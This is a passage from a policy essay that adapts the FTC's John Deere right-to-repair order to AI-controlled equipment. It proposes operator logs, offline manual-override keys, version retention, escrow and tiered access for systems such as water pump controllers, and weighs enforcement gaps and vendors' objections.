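One company that supplies engines for a limited number of Deere models can still block some repairs. Until it agrees, Deere does not have to let owners clear codes, run interactive tests, replace or reprogram ECUs, or replace engines where the work involves that supplier's ECUs or software. Deere must use its "reasonable best efforts" to obtain approval and release the functions within 90 days of getting it, but the supplier faces no deadline. The supplier's name is in a confidential appendix, so a farmer cannot learn from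 the order which machines the exception affects.

This part of the order also seems to contain a drafting error. The definition of the supplier's approval refers to functions c, d, i, j and k on the FTC's list, while the rollout schedule refers to d, e, j, k and l. Each letter in the schedule is one place later than in the definition, so the drafters probably inserted a function near the top of the list and forgot to update the definition. If the definition is taken literally, the supplier must approve the sharing of fluid sampling but not of engine replacement. Naming the functions would have avoided the confusion.

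An AI mandate would run into the same problem with model developers. A company that sells pump controllers may be willing to give customers full logs and a year's notice of changes, but it cannot promise either if the developer of the model in its controllers refuses to cooperate. The mandate should require vendors to get their suppliers' consent before selling the system, while the vendors can still choose another supplier.

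### Whether the order is in force

Such an order has the force of law only once a judge has signed it, as the FTC noted when it announced the settlement. The date is blank in the copy filed in July, and the FTC's case page still listed the case as pending after the announcement. *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*, an undated legal analysis from the National Agricultural Law Center, describes final court approval as still to come. None of these three sources shows that Judge Iain Johnston has signed the order, so its legal status is unclear in early December 2026.

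Deere has agreed to comply with the order while it waits for the judge to sign it, but the deadlines for its reports and its letters to owners run from the day of signing. If the order is still unsigned on 31 December, Deere will reach the last fixed date in its rollout before any report is due.

By that date owners should have offline diagnosis and reprogramming, fluid sampling, notice of Deere's product improvement programmes, near-real-time information about their machines' health, and the rest of the solutions database. Until then Deere only has to show them solutions for repairs that need reprogramming. *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control* (Martin, 2026) reports that Deere had added temporary emissions overrides to PRO Service by early August. Outsiders will find it harder to check the functions due in December, because Deere reports to the FTC and the states, and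 nothing in the order requires anyone to publish those reports. An access mandate for AI-controlled systems could easily improve on this by making vendors' reports public.

### Enforcement of state repair laws

A statute can cover every manufacturer, but someone has to enforce it. Legislators introduced more than 50 repair bills in 22 states in 2026, according to PIRG figures in Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026). Karl Bode wrote in that article that he had yet to see a state enforce any of the new laws, some of which are nearly four or five years old. He did not conduct a systematic survey, and an attorney general may have settled some complaints quietly. Still, his account is consistent with the FTC's allegation that Colorado's farm equipment law did not change what Deere offered there.

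Acme Revival, a business that connects customers with repair technicians, filed the first lawsuits under Colorado's right-to-repair laws in 2026. It sued Toast, which makes restaurant payment systems, and the camera makers Owl Labs and Blackmagic Design. According to Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026), Acme alleges that it received hundreds of requests to repair Toast's devices and could not complete some of the work because Toast failed or refused to provide the materials. The state has not acted, so these suits will test whether a private company can get results on its own.

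Newer laws in Texas, Connecticut and Kansas do not allow private suits, so only the attorney general can act against a manufacturer, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). Texas gives manufacturers up to a year after a device first goes on sale there to supply parts, tools and documentation. It also allows them to require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part or tool works, so a manufacturer can obey the law and still control each repair. The association, which represents repair shops, warns its members that a law does not guarantee them parts.

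An operator of an AI system may need help sooner than a public prosecutor can provide it. A mandate could let operators sue, but even a quick lawsuit takes months. A remedy that needs no court, such as the right to stop paying the vendor until it restores access, would be more useful.

### The clauses rewritten for an AI controller

The table adapts the Deere order to an AI system that controls equipment.

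| Deere order | Equivalent for an AI controller | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with dealers | Parity with the vendor's own support engineers | A weaker set of diagnostics for customers |
| Reading and clearing fault codes | Logs of inputs, outputs, settings and model version that the operator can export without asking | Logs that stay on the vendor's server |
| Resetting locks | Credentials for stopping the AI and taking manual control, held by the operator | A "manual" button that only the vendor can unlock |
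| Reprogramming ECUs | The right to stay on a tested model version or return to it, and 180 days' notice before it is retired | Unannounced changes and rushed replacements |
| Emissions override during repair | Permission to bypass a faulty sensor while someone repairs it, with a record of the bypass | A shutdown caused only by a bad reading |
| Offline mode | Stopping, manual control and log reading without the vendor's server | One network failure that disables everything |
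| Seven pricing factors | Access included in the purchase price | Tools too expensive to use |
| New tools at 50 per cent of dealers | New tools due once the vendor's engineers use them on any customer's live system | A permanent "pilot" |
| No retaliation | No loss of support, warranty or discounts after an override | Operators who hesitate to intervene |
| Reports to the FTC and states | Published reports on response times, refused requests and known failures | Compliance that nobody can check |
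| Ten-year term | Access for as long as the operator runs the system, backed by escrow | A vendor that closes or ends support |

The 180-day notice period is a judgement. Anthropic gave about that much notice for two models in early 2025, so it is feasible, and it would give a water company time to repeat a failed test. It would also require developers to keep old models running for longer.

Escrow is an arrangement in which a neutral company holds something the vendor owns and releases it to the customer if a named event occurs. For a pump controller, it could work like this:

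1. The vendor deposits the software, settings, passwords, installation instructions and test cases, and updates the deposit after every release.
2. The escrow company installs everything on a clean computer to check that it runs without the vendor.
3. The contract names the events that trigger a release, such as bankruptcy, the end of support, or a loss of access that lasts more than 10 days.
4. After such an event, the water company receives a copy and a licence to use it at its own plant.

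The second step is easy to skip, but without it the company may find out during a bankruptcy that a file is missing. Owners of Revolv's home hubs would have needed such a deposit when Nest shut down the server.

A vendor can deposit only what it has the right to share. If the controller relies on a hosted model, the vendor does not have the weights, and the developer is unlikely to provide them. The vendor could instead deposit an open-weight model or a simple program with fixed rules that the water company has already tested as a substitute. Escrow can protect a plant whose vendor closes next month, but it is too slow to help an operator whose tank will be empty in 20 minutes.

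### One clause at the water works

For that emergency the operator needs the credential clause. A careless draft might require the vendor to "provide a means of switching to manual control". The vendor could satisfy this with a password that expires every 90 days, one that works only after a server confirms it, or one that cuts power to the pumps. A tighter clause would contain these terms:

- Before the controller first runs the pumps, the vendor supplies two physical keys. Turning either one gives the operator manual control, with the pumps still running at their current speed.
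- The keys work without a network connection, and the vendor cannot disable them remotely.
- The vendor tests the keys again after every software update.
- The system records each use of a key, but nobody has to approve it in advance.
- The water company may test the keys whenever it likes. If one fails, the company stops paying the vendor's fees until it works.

In the earlier example, the operator needed 13 of the 20 minutes available, which leaves 7 to fetch a key. If the key is in a control room cabinet that takes a minute to reach, she finishes after 14 minutes. If the company keeps both keys with a manager who lives 15 minutes away, she finishes after 28, and the town has been without pressure for 8 minutes even though the vendor did everything the clause required. A rule that two people must turn the key together would also fail on a night shift with one operator.

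An operator who takes over with the key may also mistakenly speed up pumps that are short of water. If the pumps keep their current speed at the moment of transfer, turning the key does no harm by itself. A separate pressure switch at the inlet could also stop the pumps before they run dry, whoever is controlling them. The switch costs money, but it addresses the hazard directly without keeping the operator away from the controls.

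### Where repair is a poor guide

A tractor repair is finished when the machine meets its factory specifications, and the FTC used this end point to define what Deere has to share. A specification for a learned controller can state the highest permitted pump speed, but not the right speed in every situation, because nobody wrote a rule for that. Returning to an earlier version is plainly repair and retraining the model is plainly modification, but changing a pressure threshold or a language model's written instructions could be either. A contract can list the settings an operator may change, with the permitted range for each, and make the operator responsible for any changes outside those limits. Even so, a small change in wording can alter a language model's behaviour more than a large change in a threshold.

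A farmer who reprograms a tractor changes only that tractor, but altering a hosted model's weights may affect thousands of customers, so no single operator can have a right to do it. The vendor's full logs also contain other customers' data. A mandate should therefore cover what belongs to one operator: her logs, settings, choice of version and the connection between the model and her pumps. Operators can also make access cheaper by sharing the cost. Suppose keeping an old version running costs $240,000 a year. No small water company could pay for that alone, but 200 of them could pay $1,200 each.

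Another limit of parity is that it entitles operators only to what the vendor's own staff have, which mattered less for tractors. If an AI vendor's engineers cannot explain why the controller slowed the pumps, parity will not get the operator an explanation either. A mandate could require vendors to produce some of the missing knowledge by running an agreed set of fault tests on each new version, publishing the results and telling every customer when someone finds a new failure. This would cost vendors more than sharing existing files, so it is easier to justify for pumps and ventilators than for office software.

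The main difficulty in applying the Deere order's approach to AI is that many AI vendors have no dealers, and the order uses dealers as its measure twice, for parity and for the 50 per cent threshold. Support engineers are the nearest substitute, but a vendor could leave them with the same weak tools as its customers and send difficult cases to its research staff. Drafters could compare operators with the vendor's largest customers instead, but those customers may not have much access either. A mandate for AI systems therefore has to rely mainly on the list of functions, with a timed test for each. Parity is still worth including, because it covers tools that the drafters did not think of.

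### Vendors' objections and tiered access

AI vendors could adopt most of the case manufacturers have already developed against broad access rules. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturers Support Repair Access* argues that many repair proposals actually create a right to modify products. It warns that these proposals would expose source code to competitors and foreign actors, interfere with federally required controls, let attackers in through diagnostic tools, and allow repairers to disable safety features.

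The objection about source code is the easiest to answer. Apart from escrow, nothing in the table requires a vendor to reveal code or weights, and the Deere order lets Deere keep all its intellectual property. A model's reasoning text is a harder case, because competitors could train their own models on it.

The security objection is more serious for a water supply than for a tractor. A stolen credential could let someone stop the pumps in a whole town, and a credential stored on the plant's network might be within reach of the AI system it is meant to stop. The first function on the FTC's list is itself a safeguard, since it authenticates users and checks that they have permission to see a particular machine's details. Deere may also require the owner's consent before an independent shop uses the tools. An AI mandate could go further by matching each power to a check:

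| Person | Access | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Stop the AI, take over, read recent logs | Physical key or local log-in, with a record of each use |
| Trained technician | Change listed settings, return to an earlier version | Personal credential from a body the vendor does not control |
| Accident investigator | Replay decisions, read the reasoning text from one incident | Confidentiality agreement |
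| Vendor or model developer | Change the weights | Tests before release |

Vendors could use tiers as a new way to withhold access if they decided which functions belonged in each one. The mandate should therefore assign functions to tiers itself, as the Deere order does by listing functions. It should also set a time limit for approving technicians, so that delays do not effectively deny them access.

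The manufacturers' best argument is that one rule for every product would be wasteful. They want policymakers to address proven gaps in particular industries. This applies to AI too, since a recruiter who has several days to question a ranking does not need a physical key. The time condition is a reasonable way to limit a mandate, which should give operators the tools only where harm can occur before the vendor would reliably respond.

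### Buying access instead of legislating for it

Buyers can write most of these terms into a contract without waiting for a new law. The best time to do this is while vendors are still competing for the sale. Even the US military, one of the world's largest buyers, has struggled to recover access after a purchase.

The US armed services lack technical data they need to maintain some of their own weapons. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that F-35 fighters could perform at least one of their missions only about 55 per cent of the time. It said the causes included a lack of technical data, training and spare parts, so better data alone would not have solved the problem.

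In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to seek repair rights in its existing contracts and include them in new ones. Both houses of Congress then put repair provisions into their versions of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed them from the final text that December. The services therefore entered 2026 without a general legal right to obtain repair data and still had to negotiate for it in each contract.

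A water company has far less bargaining power than the Army, but if it has not yet bought a controller, it can refuse any product whose vendor will not supply the keys and the logs. The Air Force, by contrast, cannot easily replace the F-35. Utilities that negotiate together could also make the disconnection test part of acceptance, withholding the final payment until an operator has run the pumps with the vendor's server unplugged. A contract's main weakness is that it protects only those who negotiate it, whereas a statute could give the same minimum terms to a town that bought its controller without a lawyer.

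Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who once led Twitter's work on ethical machine learning, proposed a broader right in a 2024 TED talk, *Your Right to Repair AI Systems*, and related writing. Under her proposal, people could run diagnostics on AI systems, report faults and see how companies fix them. Outside specialists could also write patches or adapt a system for a customer.

Her proposal covers people affected by an AI system as well as the organisations that run it. A job applicant rejected by a ranking tool has no contract with the tool's vendor, so the procurement route does not help the applicant. The proposal also includes outside testers, who may find failures that neither the vendor nor the operator thought to look for.

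It is less suited to emergencies. Reporting a fault and waiting for a patch might improve the controller next month, but the operator on shift needs a way to run the pumps tonight. Hosted models are also difficult for outside specialists to patch, because a specialist who cannot change the weights can only add software around them, such as a filter that rejects implausible pump speeds. For a water works, that filter might be the most useful patch, since it would work with any model the vendor used.
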